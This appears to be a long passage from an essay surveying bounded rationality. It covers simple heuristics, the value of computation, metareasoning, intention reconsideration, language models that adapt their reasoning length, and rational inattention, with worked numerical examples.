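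Suppose a commuter wants to estimate her average journey time. The true average is 30 minutes, and individual journey times have a variance of 36. If she takes the mean of *n* recorded journeys, her estimate has no bias and a variance of 36/*n*. If she ignores the records and always assumes 33 minutes, her estimate has no variance and a squared bias of 9. With two recorded journeys, the mean has an expected squared error of 18, so assuming 33 minutes is more accurate. With four journeys the two methods are equally accurate, and with nine the mean is better, with an expected squared error of 4.

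The division is standard statistics, but it doesn't establish that simple rules are better in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the formula holds for squared errors, and that bias and variance combine differently if every wrong answer counts as equally bad. It also reports a comparison of simple models on many data sets. Almost every data set had some simple model that predicted well, but no single model did well on all of them. So a person who relies on simple rules still has to know which one suits the problem.

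She also needs to know what to look at. The psychologist Robyn Dawes once predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. Of 30 happily married couples, only two fought more often than they made love, whereas all 12 unhappy couples did. The formula takes seconds to apply, but someone had to realise that these were the two things to count. Dawes stressed that people choose the variables. He had already recognised what was relevant before he wrote the formula down, so the formula does not solve Dreyfus's problem of how a reasoner does this.

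Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018) raised a deeper objection in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*. They proved that take-the-best and a rule that counts clues are equivalent to forms of Bayesian regression with infinitely strong prior assumptions. Ordinary regression, which has no prior assumptions, is at the other end of the same range. In all their simulations, priors of intermediate strength performed best. These give weak information less weight but don't discard it.

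The commuter can do the same. With two recorded journeys, she could give their mean a weight of one third and her assumption of 33 minutes a weight of two thirds. The expected squared error is then $\tfrac{4}{9} \times 9 + \tfrac{1}{9} \times 18 = 6$, lower than the 9 she gets by ignoring the journeys and the 18 she gets by relying on them alone. But she can work out these weights only if she knows how wrong her assumption is likely to be. If she doesn't, ignoring the records may be a reasonable choice, especially if she is in a hurry.

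This result limits how far Gigerenzer's argument applies to an advanced reasoner. A reasoner with ample computing power can get the benefits of a simple rule by giving unreliable evidence little weight, so considering more evidence needn't make its predictions worse. But it still has to learn how reliable the evidence is.

### Splitting money equally

Investment offers a practical test of the argument because the optimal method is well known and its results are easy to measure. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money among assets to get the best return for a given level of risk. His method uses each asset's expected return, how much that return varies, and how each pair of assets moves together. For 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances from past prices. A much simpler rule, putting an equal share into each asset, requires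 no estimates.

Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the equal split with 14 optimising models on seven sets of data. Many of these models were designed to reduce the damage done by bad estimates, but none did consistently better than the equal split in later periods. They also calculated how much data the basic optimising method would need before it could be expected to beat the equal split. With figures typical of the American stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and about 6,000 months for 50. Investors commonly use five or ten years of data.

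The equal split does better in these tests because estimation errors reduce the optimisers' performance more than better diversification improves it. Faster calculation would not change this, since the computer already finds the exact optimum for the estimates it is given.

Critics argued that the test was unfair to optimisation. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington (2010) blamed the practice of estimating expected returns from a few recent years, which can produce assumptions no sensible investor would make. When they used longer records, or simple but plausible guesses, optimised portfolios did better than equal ones. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek (2012) found that the original comparison favoured the equal split by comparing it with very aggressive portfolios. Their own strategies, which adjusted holdings to changes in risk, beat the equal split even after trading costs.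 Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou (2011) combined the equal split with optimising methods, and the combination usually did better than the equal split alone, much as the work of Parpart and colleagues would suggest.

The equal split is therefore a good rule for someone with little data and no trustworthy forecasts, but some investors can do better. It also leaves the investor with the important decision of which assets to choose. Splitting money equally between a diversified fund and a failing company puts half of it in the failing company.

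### Rational inquiry

A quick method can be the sensible one to use and still give the wrong answer, so it is unclear whether someone who uses it is being rational. Simon later distinguished *substantive* rationality, which concerns whether a choice is good, from *procedural* rationality, which concerns whether the person reached it sensibly. The philosopher David Thorstad develops the procedural side in *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024). On his account, how someone should inquire depends on what the inquiry can be expected to achieve, taking into account the time and effort it takes, and she inquires rationally if she responds correctly to the reasons this gives her. Checking one more source is worthwhile when a great deal depends on the answer, but otherwise may waste time.

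In the earlier *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), Thorstad argued that we should judge a person's thinking separately from the act it leads to. Suppose the woman with the cup decides that the choice deserves only two seconds' thought, then drops the cup in the recycling bin. On her evidence, the recycling bin has an expected utility of −2 and general waste has 0, so she chose the worse option. On Thorstad's approach, we can say she was rational to think for only two seconds but irrational to choose the recycling bin. The alternatives are to weaken the standard for acts until her choice counts as rational, or to call any act rational if it results from rational thinking.

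Keeping the judgements separate preserves expected utility as a standard for acts without requiring people to calculate it every time. Someone who wants a single verdict on what the woman should have done may find this unsatisfying. She could have met the standard for acts only by luck or by thinking about the cup for longer than it warranted.

Another difficulty is that judging an inquiry by its expected consequences seems to require foresight again, this time about the consequences of inquiring. A consequentialist can reply, as Kawall did for the ideal observer, that a standard of rightness need not be a procedure that people follow. The woman can respond correctly to the small stakes by habit, without calculating the value of another second's thought. But a habit suited to ordinary cups will fail her on the rare occasion when what she is about to throw away is dangerous, and she may not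 notice the difference in a two-second glance.

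## When should a reasoner stop thinking and act?

Two seconds may be long enough to look at an ordinary cup but far too short for something dangerous, so a reasoner needs a way to judge how much thought each case deserves. The mathematician I. J. Good made this question part of the theory of rational choice. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes his 1971 distinction between two kinds of rationality. "Type I" rationality maximises expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort. "Type II" rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

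A type I chess player makes the best move, however long it takes to find. A type II player with three minutes a move examines the positions that will lead it to the best move it can find in that time. Deciding which positions to examine is *metareasoning*, or reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop.

In the 1980s computer scientists began to build Good's idea into programs. Eric Horvitz applied it to programs that gave medical advice, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied it to game-playing and other search problems in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). They treated a computation as an action whose benefits and drawbacks a program can estimate. This suggests that a reasoner should stop thinking when the benefits of further thought would no longer outweigh the drawbacks.

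### What a thought is worth

The *value of a computation* is the expected value of the best act after the computation, minus the value of the best act now, minus the cost of the delay:

$$\text{VOC}(c) = E\Bigl[\max_a U_c(a)\Bigr] - \max_a U(a) - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here $U(a)$ is the reasoner's current estimate of the expected utility of act *a*, and $U_c(a)$ is the estimate it would have after computation *c*. The reasoner doesn't yet know the result of *c*, so it has to average over the possible results.

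Suppose act A is worth 10. Act B has an expected value of 9, but some thought would show it to be worth either 15 or 3, with equal chance. Without thinking, the reasoner takes A and gets 10. If it thinks first, half the time it finds that B is worth 15 and takes B, and half the time it finds that B is worth 3 and takes A. Its average result is (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5, which is 2.5 more than it gets without thinking. If the delay reduces the result by 1, thinking still has a net gain of 1.5. If the delay reduces the result by 3, thinking has a net loss of 0.5, and the reasoner should take A immediately.

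Thinking about B produces a gain only because it might change the choice. If A were worth 12, the same thought about B would gain only 1.5. If A were worth 15 or more, the thought would gain nothing, however uncertain B remained. A reasoner can therefore leave many consequences unexamined without loss, as long as nothing it might discover about them would change what it does.

A reasoner may have all the facts and still be uncertain, as with Savage's bet on a digit of π. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) gives the example of someone choosing between $100 and a bet that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. Until he works out whether the number is prime, Lipman represents him as thinking both answers possible, although one of them is logically impossible. Computing means discovering which possibilities are inconsistent and ruling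 them out.

If someone picked the number at random, we can calculate how much the test is worth. About one in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime, so the gamble is worth $199.83 on average without testing. The test would change his choice about once in 1,150 times, getting him $100 instead of nothing, so it is worth about nine cents. If he sees that the last digit is even, further thought is worth nothing. If the last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9, the test is worth about 22 cents. He shouldn't do it by hand, but he might as well if he has a computer that can do it in under a second.

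The formula requires a forecast of what thinking will reveal. In Lipman's example the forecast comes from number theory, but usually the reasoner has to rely on experience. *Reflection and Action under Scarce Resources* (1989), by Horvitz, Gregory Cooper and David Heckerman, defines the value of computation by how likely it is to change the probabilities on which a decision depends. A medical program, for instance, might have to estimate whether another minute of calculation could raise the probability it assigns to a disease enough to make treatment the better choice. They propose that a program learn to make such estimates offline, by studying how its calculations progressed on earlier problems, with more attention to the kinds of problem it is likely to meet.

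### Stopping too early

Judging computations one at a time is simple, but it can go wrong when only several together would change the choice. Suppose A is again worth 10, and B has an expected value of 5. The reasoner has yet to work out two separate facts about B, each equally likely to raise or lower its value by 4. Working out either fact alone can raise B to at most 9, which is still less than A. Neither computation has any benefit by itself, so a reasoner that judges them singly will stop if they take any time or effort.

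Together, the two computations have a one in four chance of showing that B is worth 13. That would improve the result by 3, so the average gain is 0.75. If each computation takes 0.2 off the result, doing both gives a net gain of 0.35. The reasoner does better if it works out the first fact and continues only if that fact favors B. It then skips the second computation half the time, which raises the net gain to 0.45.

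Russell and Wefald knew their method had this weakness and accepted it to get a quick estimate. A reasoner could instead evaluate sequences of computations, but the number of sequences grows in the same way as the number of plans in Stenseke's analysis. Russell and Subramanian say that the metareasoning often becomes a larger problem than the reasoning it was supposed to shorten.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, ask how a reasoner should divide its time between choosing a method and using it. In an invented example, a reasoner has ten seconds and can at first do one unit of work per second. Each second it spends choosing a better method adds one unit per second to its speed. If it starts work at once, it does 10 units. If it spends *m* seconds choosing, it does $(1+m)(10-m)$ units, which peaks at 30.25 when *m* is 4.5. If it spends nine seconds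 choosing, it works ten times as fast but has only one second left, so it again does 10 units.

### Answers that improve with time

A reasoner that stops early gets no answer from a calculation that produces one only at the end. An *anytime algorithm* always has an answer available and tends to improve it as time passes. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in 1988, and Horvitz had described "flexible" algorithms of the same kind the year before. Many chess programs work this way. They search one move ahead, then two, then three, and when time runs out they play the best move from the last search they completed.

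A reasoner can decide when to stop if it knows how the quality of its answer usually grows. Suppose a perfect answer is worth 10, the first second of work produces an answer worth 5, and each further second halves the remaining shortfall. The answer is then worth 7.5 after two seconds, 8.75 after three and about 9.4 after four. If each second of delay subtracts 1 from the answer's value, the third second is worthwhile because it adds 1.25, but the fourth adds only 0.625, so the reasoner should stop after three. Looking only one second ahead works here because the improvements shrink steadily. If the quality stays level for a while and then jumps, a reasoner that looks only one second ahead will stop too early.

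Some methods have to know in advance how long they will have. A scheduler given eight seconds may organise its work differently from one given four. A reasoner can turn such a method into an anytime algorithm by running it for one second, then starting again with two seconds, then four, then eight, and keeping the best result so far. In the worst case, the interruption comes just before the eight-second run finishes, when nearly fifteen seconds have passed and the longest finished run took four. However long the reasoner continues, its answer is as good as one it could have had from a single run of about a quarter of the time, so a machine four times as fast would make up the loss.

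### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard that includes the cost of metareasoning. They call an agent *bounded-optimal* if it runs the best program available for its machine and its surroundings:

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

*M* is the machine, $L_M$ is the set of all programs it can run, and **E** is the range of environments it might be in, each with a probability. *V* is the average value of what happens when the machine runs program *l* in those environments. A chess program that always finds the perfect move but loses on time has a low *V*, because *V* depends on the results of its games.

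A type II reasoner looks for the best series of computations for each decision. The designer of a bounded-optimal agent instead looks for the program that works best across all the decisions the agent will face. That program may or may not include metareasoning. If deciding how long to think takes more time than it saves, the best program may have the agent think for three seconds every time, even though that is too long or too short for many of the decisions.

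Russell and Subramanian show that designers can sometimes find the best program for a machine with limited time. They consider a machine that reads the address on a letter and must send it to a bin before the next letter arrives. It has several recognition methods, some quick and some accurate, and uses the best answer it has completed when time runs out. They prove that if the machine knows its deadline, it should run only the most accurate method that can finish in time. If the deadline is uncertain, the order of the methods matters.

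Suppose a machine must finish with each letter before the next one arrives. In this invented example, a quick method takes two seconds and has a value of 0.6, while a careful one takes six seconds and has a value of 0.9. If the machine knows it has seven seconds, it should use the careful method alone. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds, the careful method alone is worth only 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, because the machine has only a 40% chance of finishing in time. The quick method alone is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Running the quick method first and then the careful one is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54, because the quick method adds two seconds but provides an answer to use if the letter arrives before the careful method finishes.

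Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, apply a similar idea to people. Among the mental strategies a human brain could carry out, they look for the one that gives the best results after deducting the time and effort it takes. They then compare this strategy with what people do. For example, someone asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start from 100 °C and adjust downward, but stop while the estimate is still too high. In their account, each further adjustment improves the estimate by less, so it can be sensible to stop before the error is gone. This predicts that errors will be larger when time is more valuable and smaller when mistakes have worse consequences.

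Resource rationality differs from bounded optimality mainly in its purpose. Lieder and Griffiths try to explain human behaviour, while Russell and Subramanian want to program a machine. A psychologist who is free to decide which strategies are available and how much time and effort each takes could make almost any mistake look optimal. The explanation is more convincing when it predicts something that researchers did not use to set those amounts, such as how errors will change under time pressure.

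### Deciding how to decide

Thinking about how long to think also takes time, so a reasoner might have to decide how long to spend on that, and so on. Thorstad illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The saver can choose an amount, first choose a way of deciding, or first think about how to choose that way of deciding, and there is no obvious last level. If each choice has to be justified by another before it is made, the saver will never choose an amount.

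A reasoner can avoid deliberating forever if it makes some choices without further deliberation. Batali (1985), in *A Proposal for Research With the Goal of Formulating a Computational Theory of Rational Action*, calls these "wired-in" actions. An agent works out in advance what to do in a certain kind of situation, then changes its own program to do this automatically. It needs some wired-in actions from the start, because without any it could never act, and it can add more as it gains experience. A wired-in response may turn out badly in a particular case, even if wiring it in was reasonable given what the agent knew and how much time it had.

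Bounded optimality moves the problem to a designer, whose thinking can serve many decisions. If an hour (3,600 seconds) of design saves a program one second on each of 10,000 decisions, it saves 10,000 seconds in total. Learning can achieve the same thing without a designer. This reply is convincing for decisions that recur, but less so for a rare or new one, which offers little experience to learn from and has no later decisions that could benefit from the same thinking.

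Finding the best program may itself be intractable. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, which could hold about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs. At least one of them must be best, but Russell and Subramanian do not identify it. Their proofs cover much simpler machines, which choose from a short list of methods whose speed and quality are already known. They also define a weaker standard, under which a program need only match the best one when given a machine that is faster by some constant factor. This makes good designs easier to build from parts, but a program can meet the standard and still be far from the best on the machine its owner has.

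Lipman defends the assumption that a limited agent chooses the optimal way to decide. He starts with the agent's possible acts and its beliefs about them. He then adds every computation that could resolve its uncertainty about those acts. The agent may also be uncertain about these computations, so he adds every way to resolve that uncertainty, and so on. He proves that if this continues far enough, possibly beyond any ordinary infinite sequence, it reaches a fixed point, where another round adds nothing. The model then includes every act and every way to think about what to do, and the agent takes the option that seems best to it.

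Lipman is describing how an economist could build a consistent model of the agent, not steps the agent itself goes through, and he allows that the agent's beliefs about its options might be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". His theorem therefore removes a logical objection to such models but doesn't help a reasoner decide when to stop. Thorstad doubts that a problem with infinitely many levels has much to do with the problems bounded agents face. He also notes a less encouraging result from 2000, in which Philippe Mongin found a solution only when the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same act whatever the evidence.

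The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that the reasoner stop deliberating at some level and settle for something satisfactory. Thorstad objects that this assumes what it needs to prove. The reasoner has no guarantee that acting without more thought will turn out satisfactorily, and to satisfice it must set an aspiration level, which it could also deliberate about.

Thorstad's own reply builds on his distinction between what to do and how to decide. A person faces only the levels at which she can act for reasons, probably just the first few. If thinking about some higher level would take more effort than it could be worth, she should do nothing at that level. She may need only a feeling of difficulty or doubt to know when to slow down.

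Thorstad's reply seems the most plausible to me for people, and the argument from design seems the most plausible for machines. But neither lets a reasoner be sure it has thought for the right length of time, because that would require knowing what further thought would have shown.

### Plans as a way to think less

In Good's approach, a reasoner weighs afresh at each decision whether more thought is worth the time and effort. People avoid much of this weighing by making plans and sticking to them. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention on this observation, and Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned it into a design for an artificial agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*.

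Suppose someone intends to be at a meeting at one o'clock. She no longer has to compare everything she might do at that time. She now has to work out how to get there, and she can ignore any option that would make her miss the meeting. Her plan can leave out details, such as her route, because she may learn something useful before she has to choose.

In the design by Bratman and colleagues, a filter first checks whether each new option is compatible with the agent's existing plans. The agent considers compatible options and ignores the rest, unless a second mechanism, the "filter override", flags an incompatible option as important enough to consider anyway. The agent may still reject that option after considering it.

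Bratman and colleagues imagine a robot called Rosie that repairs computer equipment. She brings a new picture tube to replace the one in a faulty display, but finds that someone has turned the contrast down. She reconsiders and turns it up, which is far cheaper than fitting a new tube. In another case, she finds that she could repair the old tube. She compares repair with replacement and correctly decides that repair is slightly better, but the comparison takes more time than the repair saves, so she would have done better to fit the new tube without making the comparison.

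An ideal override would make Rosie reconsider only when this would lead to a worthwhile change. Bratman and colleagues argue that no such mechanism is possible in their design, and point out that it would make deliberation redundant, because Rosie could adopt the new option as soon as the override picked it out. A useful override therefore has to make mistakes. A more sensitive one wastes more of her time, and a less sensitive one makes her miss more opportunities.

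Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that checking whether to reconsider must take less effort than reconsidering, or the agent might as well deliberate from scratch every time. He proposes that an agent reconsider when an excluded option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can judge with almost no effort. For example, someone with tickets for a Broadway musical might reconsider on hearing that one of her favourite artists will be playing near home the same night. She can recognise the artist's name without comparing the two trips. Because the agent checks only respects that are easy to judge, the rule takes little effort to apply, but it can miss an option that is better overall without standing out in any of them.

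*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world built to study questions such as how often an agent should reconsider its plans. The agent moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes with tiles, while holes and obstacles appear and disappear. A hole can disappear while the agent is still deciding which one to fill.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation to compare "bold" agents, which finished each plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When it changed fast, the cautious agents tended to do better, because they abandoned hopeless plans and noticed new opportunities.

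Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to buy fuel and earned more for matching a tile's shape to the hole's. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one by a statistically significant margin at nine of the 11 rates. At the slowest rate, scores varied too much to show which agent was better, and at the fastest, both did very badly.

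The advantage of commitment first grew as the world changed faster, then shrank, but it never became a disadvantage. Pollack reasons that commitment helps little in a slow world because few new options appear and the agent has plenty of time to consider them. As changes become more frequent, the agent loses more by pausing to think. In a very fast world, it completes so few tasks that it also loses a lot by missing a good one. Pollack didn't find the reversal that Kinny and Georgeff did, perhaps because her world and her version of the filter were different. Tileworld is deliberately artificial, so designers can't use either experiment to decide how committed an agent should be elsewhere. But the experiments do show that agents can gain by ignoring options, even when some of those options are better.

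### Language models that choose how long to reason

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and each additional word takes time and computing power. A model that writes the same amount for every question wastes both on easy ones, so researchers have tried to train models to adjust the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the question.

In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, Nicolò De Sabbata, Theodore Sumers and colleagues (2024) train models with a reward based directly on the value of computation. They reward a chain of reasoning for making the correct answer more probable and penalise it for its length. The three models they tested generated 20 to 37 per cent less text than with standard methods and performed about as well.

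A model can also learn when to skip reasoning. In *AdaptThink* (2025), Jiajie Zhang, Nianyi Lin and colleagues trained a small model to choose between reasoning first and answering directly. On three sets of mathematics problems, its responses became 53 per cent shorter on average and its accuracy rose by 2.4 per cent. The model doesn't have to calculate whether reasoning will be worthwhile, because it learned a policy for deciding during training. This is the learning-based reply to the regress, and it has the same limitation, that a policy learned on mathematics problems may not suit other kinds of question.

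More reasoning sometimes helps. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) kept a model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 per cent, as it sometimes corrected an earlier mistake.

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy, which the formula for the value of computation doesn't allow for. Leaving aside the time and computation it takes, thinking never has a negative expected gain in the formula, since a reasoner that learns nothing useful can still take the act it preferred at the start. But this assumes that thinking doesn't make the reasoner's estimates worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Aryo Gema, Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2025) found tasks on which longer reasoning did make models less accurate. One task asks how many fruits someone has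 if she has an apple and an orange, but adds an irrelevant probability about their varieties. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to try to use the irrelevant information. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some gave less weight to hours of study, which was the best predictor, and more to plausible but less informative facts such as hours of sleep.

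Gema and colleagues chose tasks that would expose such failures, so their results don't show how common the failures are. In *Don't Overthink It*, Michael Hassid and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and found that the shortest chains of reasoning were up to 34.5 per cent more accurate than the longest. Question difficulty can't explain this gap, because the comparison was between answers to the same question. But a chain may be long because the model made an early mistake and struggled to recover, in which case stopping it sooner would not have produced the right answer.

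A model that is able to act can also try something and see what happens, instead of thinking further. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron et al., 2025) examined about 4,000 attempts by AI agents to fix software. Agents tended to solve fewer problems when they reasoned at length about what their code would do instead of running it. Making two attempts and keeping the one with less overthinking improved the results by almost 30 per cent, and cost 43 per cent less than a setting that made the model reason for longer. Running a program is usually an easy and reversible way to find out what it does, but an agent about to delete the only copy of a file has more reason to work out the consequences first.

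## How should limited attention be divided among consequences?

A perfect reasoner can still act badly if it never notices a fact that matters. Herbert Simon discussed this limit in a 1971 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). His neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and the growing number of rabbits was leaving less lettuce in the area. Simon wrote that information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

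Simon suggested that his friends count the time they spent reading their newspaper as well as the price they paid for it. He also argued that a computer saves an organisation attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. An adviser that predicted and listed every consequence of an act would fail this test, because its user would have to read the whole list to find the few items that mattered.

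Limits on noticing differ from limits on computing. The gambler in Lipman's example can see all 500 digits of his number and lacks only the time to test whether it is prime. Someone who signs a contract without reading page nine misses a clause they might have understood in seconds. Faster computation would help the gambler, but it would help the signer only if it also let them read more pages.

### Choosing what to learn

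In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), the economist Christopher Sims wanted to explain why people and firms respond slowly and erratically to news that anyone can look up. He treated a person as a communication channel with limited capacity, like a slow internet connection. She chooses what information the channel carries and can act only on that information. The theory assumes that she calculates perfectly with it.

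The theory concerns facts that are already freely available. Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, illustrates how these differ from facts that are expensive to obtain. The head of a drug company might order a clinical trial, ask a focus group to compare two packages, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If each question has two equally likely answers, each act yields exactly one *bit* of information. But counting bits wouldn't help her decide whether to run the trial, because the trial's cost is unrelated to how long its result takes to read.

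A less reliable answer carries less than one bit. If a source is right 90 per cent of the time about a question with two equally likely answers, its answer carries about 0.53 bits. The general measure is *mutual information*, the average amount by which a signal *s* reduces uncertainty about the state of the world *x*:

$$I(x;s) = H(x) - E\bigl[H(x \mid s)\bigr]$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when someone already knows the answer. In Sims's theory, a person picks the signal that will lead to the best decisions on average, subject to a cap on *I*. The cap limits how much she learns, but she chooses the subject and the level of detail. In *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) give the example of someone whose bank charges high overdraft fees, who might look more closely at negative balances than at positive ones.

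A manager has to estimate two independent, equally important quantities, so her expected loss is the sum of their remaining variances. Both follow a bell curve, the first with variance 16 and the second with variance 1. Devoting *R* bits of attention to either quantity divides its variance by $2^{2R}$, so each whole bit cuts the variance to a quarter.

If she has one bit, she should spend all of it on the first quantity. This leaves variances of 4 and 1, for a total loss of 5. Half a bit on each would leave 8 and 0.5, and a whole bit on the second would leave 16 and 0.25. She does best by ignoring the second quantity, even though she is uncertain about it and could reduce that uncertainty.

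A little extra information about a quantity removes a fixed proportion of its remaining variance, so the reduction is largest for the quantity with the most variance left. She should therefore keep learning about the first quantity until its variance has fallen to 1, the same as the second's, which takes two bits, and then divide any further capacity equally between them. With three bits, she uses 2.5 on the first and 0.5 on the second, leaving each with a variance of 0.5.

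Importance counts in the same way as variance. If errors about the second quantity did 20 times as much damage, its variance would count as 20, and she would spend slightly more than half of a single bit on it. In 2009, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt applied this reasoning to prices. In their model, firms respond more strongly to changes in their own markets than to changes in the whole economy, because their own markets vary more.

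Selective attention greatly reduces loss only when some consequences matter more than others. A reasoner with 1,000 bits to divide among a million independent quantities that are equally uncertain and equally important does best by dividing them evenly, which reduces its total loss by about 0.14 per cent.

### Dropping small factors

Someone deciding how much to spend this month could in principle consider her income, economic growth, interest rates in Hungary and the state of the Amazon forest. Xavier Gabaix, in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014), proposes that she starts from a default picture in which everything has its usual value, and corrects it only for factors that would change her decision enough. In the simplest version, where her loss grows with the square of the error in her action, her attention to factor *i* is

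$$m_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\kappa}{\sigma_i^2\, b_i^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is how far the factor typically departs from its usual value, $b_i$ is how much a departure of one unit should change her action, and $\kappa$ measures how much effort attention takes. If $m_i$ is 0.75, she acts as if the factor had moved three quarters as far as it has. She ignores the factor if its typical effect on her action, $\sigma_i b_i$, is no greater than $\sqrt{\kappa}$.

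Some studies have estimated these fractions from what people buy. Gabaix cites one in which shoppers behaved as if they noticed 35 per cent of a tax. In another, car buyers gave the price of petrol 72 per cent of the weight it deserved, although a third study of car buyers couldn't rule out full attention.

The penalty for attention in this model is proportional to $m_i$, so if the factors vary independently, the person can decide how much attention to give each one separately. With a fixed penalty for each factor considered at all, which might seem more natural, she would have to compare whole *sets* of factors, like the customer choosing ingredients at Stenseke's salad bar.

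Sims penalizes the total amount of information, whatever it is about, whereas Gabaix penalizes attention to each factor separately. This matters when several factors bear on one decision. Suppose the manager must choose one number, ideally the sum of her two quantities. In Sims's theory she can learn about the sum directly. One bit of information reduces its variance from 17 to 4.25, whereas studying only the first quantity would reduce it to 5. Her choice responds to both quantities, on average three quarters as strongly as it should. In Gabaix's model with $\kappa = 4$, she also gives the first quantity three quarters of its proper weight, but gives the second none. In Sims's theory, then, ignoring the smaller uncertainty was optimal only because she had to estimate each quantity separately.

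Gabaix's assumption seems more realistic when nobody has already combined the figures. It also implies that the way someone presents a problem affects the answer. For example, a worker might normally expect no change in her pay or in prices, but then her pay rises by 5 per cent and prices rise by 4 per cent. If she pays full attention to her pay and half attention to prices, she thinks she is 3 per cent better off, when the true figure is about 1 per cent. She wouldn't make this mistake if a newspaper reported pay growth after inflation. A person who behaved as Sims's theory describes would reach the same estimate either way. Gabaix cites research from 1997 in which people confused money wages with real wages.

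### Simplified maps for planning

People also leave things out when they plan a series of actions. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, give the example of someone moving furniture. If her mental picture of the room includes the coffee table but not the sofa, she may plan to pull the table straight back and then stumble over the sofa. They define the value of a simplified picture *c* as

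$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $\pi_c$ is the plan that looks best in the simplified picture, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real situation, and $|c|$ is the number of causes and effects the planner keeps in mind.

To test whether people make this trade, Ho and colleagues asked 161 participants to steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles in a different arrangement. In the model, an obstacle is worth keeping in mind only if including it improves the plan by more than one step. The participants could see every obstacle, and after each maze they rated how aware they had been of each one.

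Participants reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model would keep. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by about 0.13 for each standard-deviation increase in the model's prediction. The pattern also appeared when the obstacles disappeared before the first move, which forced participants to plan the whole route in advance.

Ratings of one's own awareness are weak evidence alone, so Ho and colleagues added other measures. They designed mazes in which some obstacles affected the choice of route but lay far from the best route. Participants then saw two places and said which had contained an obstacle. They were more accurate, and more confident, about obstacles that the model included. In another version, the obstacles were invisible until participants moved the mouse over them. Participants uncovered the useful obstacles more often and looked at them for longer.

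Ho and colleagues used two comparison groups to test whether people remembered an obstacle only because they had looked at it or passed it. One group saw the same patterns for the same length of time but did not plan a route. The other followed a trail of crumbs along a route that an earlier participant had taken. What these groups remembered did not fully explain what the planners remembered.

Alternatively, people may search through the whole maze and become aware of obstacles as the search reaches them. The researchers compared their model with ten other predictors, based on search methods, distances and similar features. The model helped to predict all nine of their measures, and for each one, removing it from the combined analysis worsened the fit the most or second most. This is good evidence that planning affects what people notice, though another predictor did better on some measures.

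The experiments do not show how people find a good simplification. To make its predictions, the researchers' program solved the maze with every subset of the seven obstacles, 128 in all, which is far more work than solving the complete maze once. Ho and colleagues say their procedure is not meant to describe what happens in people's heads.

### Tests of the cost of information

Laboratory experiments give more support to the idea that people direct their attention purposefully than to Sims's measure of how much attention a task requires. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss experiments in which people judge which of two colours is more common among balls on a screen. If two cases are equally likely, finding out which one holds takes one bit of information, whether the choice is between 49 and 51 red balls or between 10 and 90. By Sims's measure the two tasks should be equally hard, but people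 find the first much harder.

In an older experiment by Shaw and Shaw, people made larger errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place, whereas Sims's measure implies that the place should make no difference. Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh found that people adjusted their attention when rewards changed, as rational inattention predicts, but a more flexible cost function for information fitted their choices better.

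Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the measure suits information that comes in the most convenient form. Someone who could ask which colour was more common would find both tasks equally easy. The measure may therefore work better for a well-labelled table of figures than for eyesight. They add that many predictions, such as that people learn more about what matters more, also hold under other reasonable measures.

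Engh (2026) shows that rational inattention is a form of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible, and uses this to extend results about finite lists of options to arbitrary sets. This theoretical work widens the range of problems economists can analyse, but it isn't evidence about how people behave.

### Knowing what to ignore

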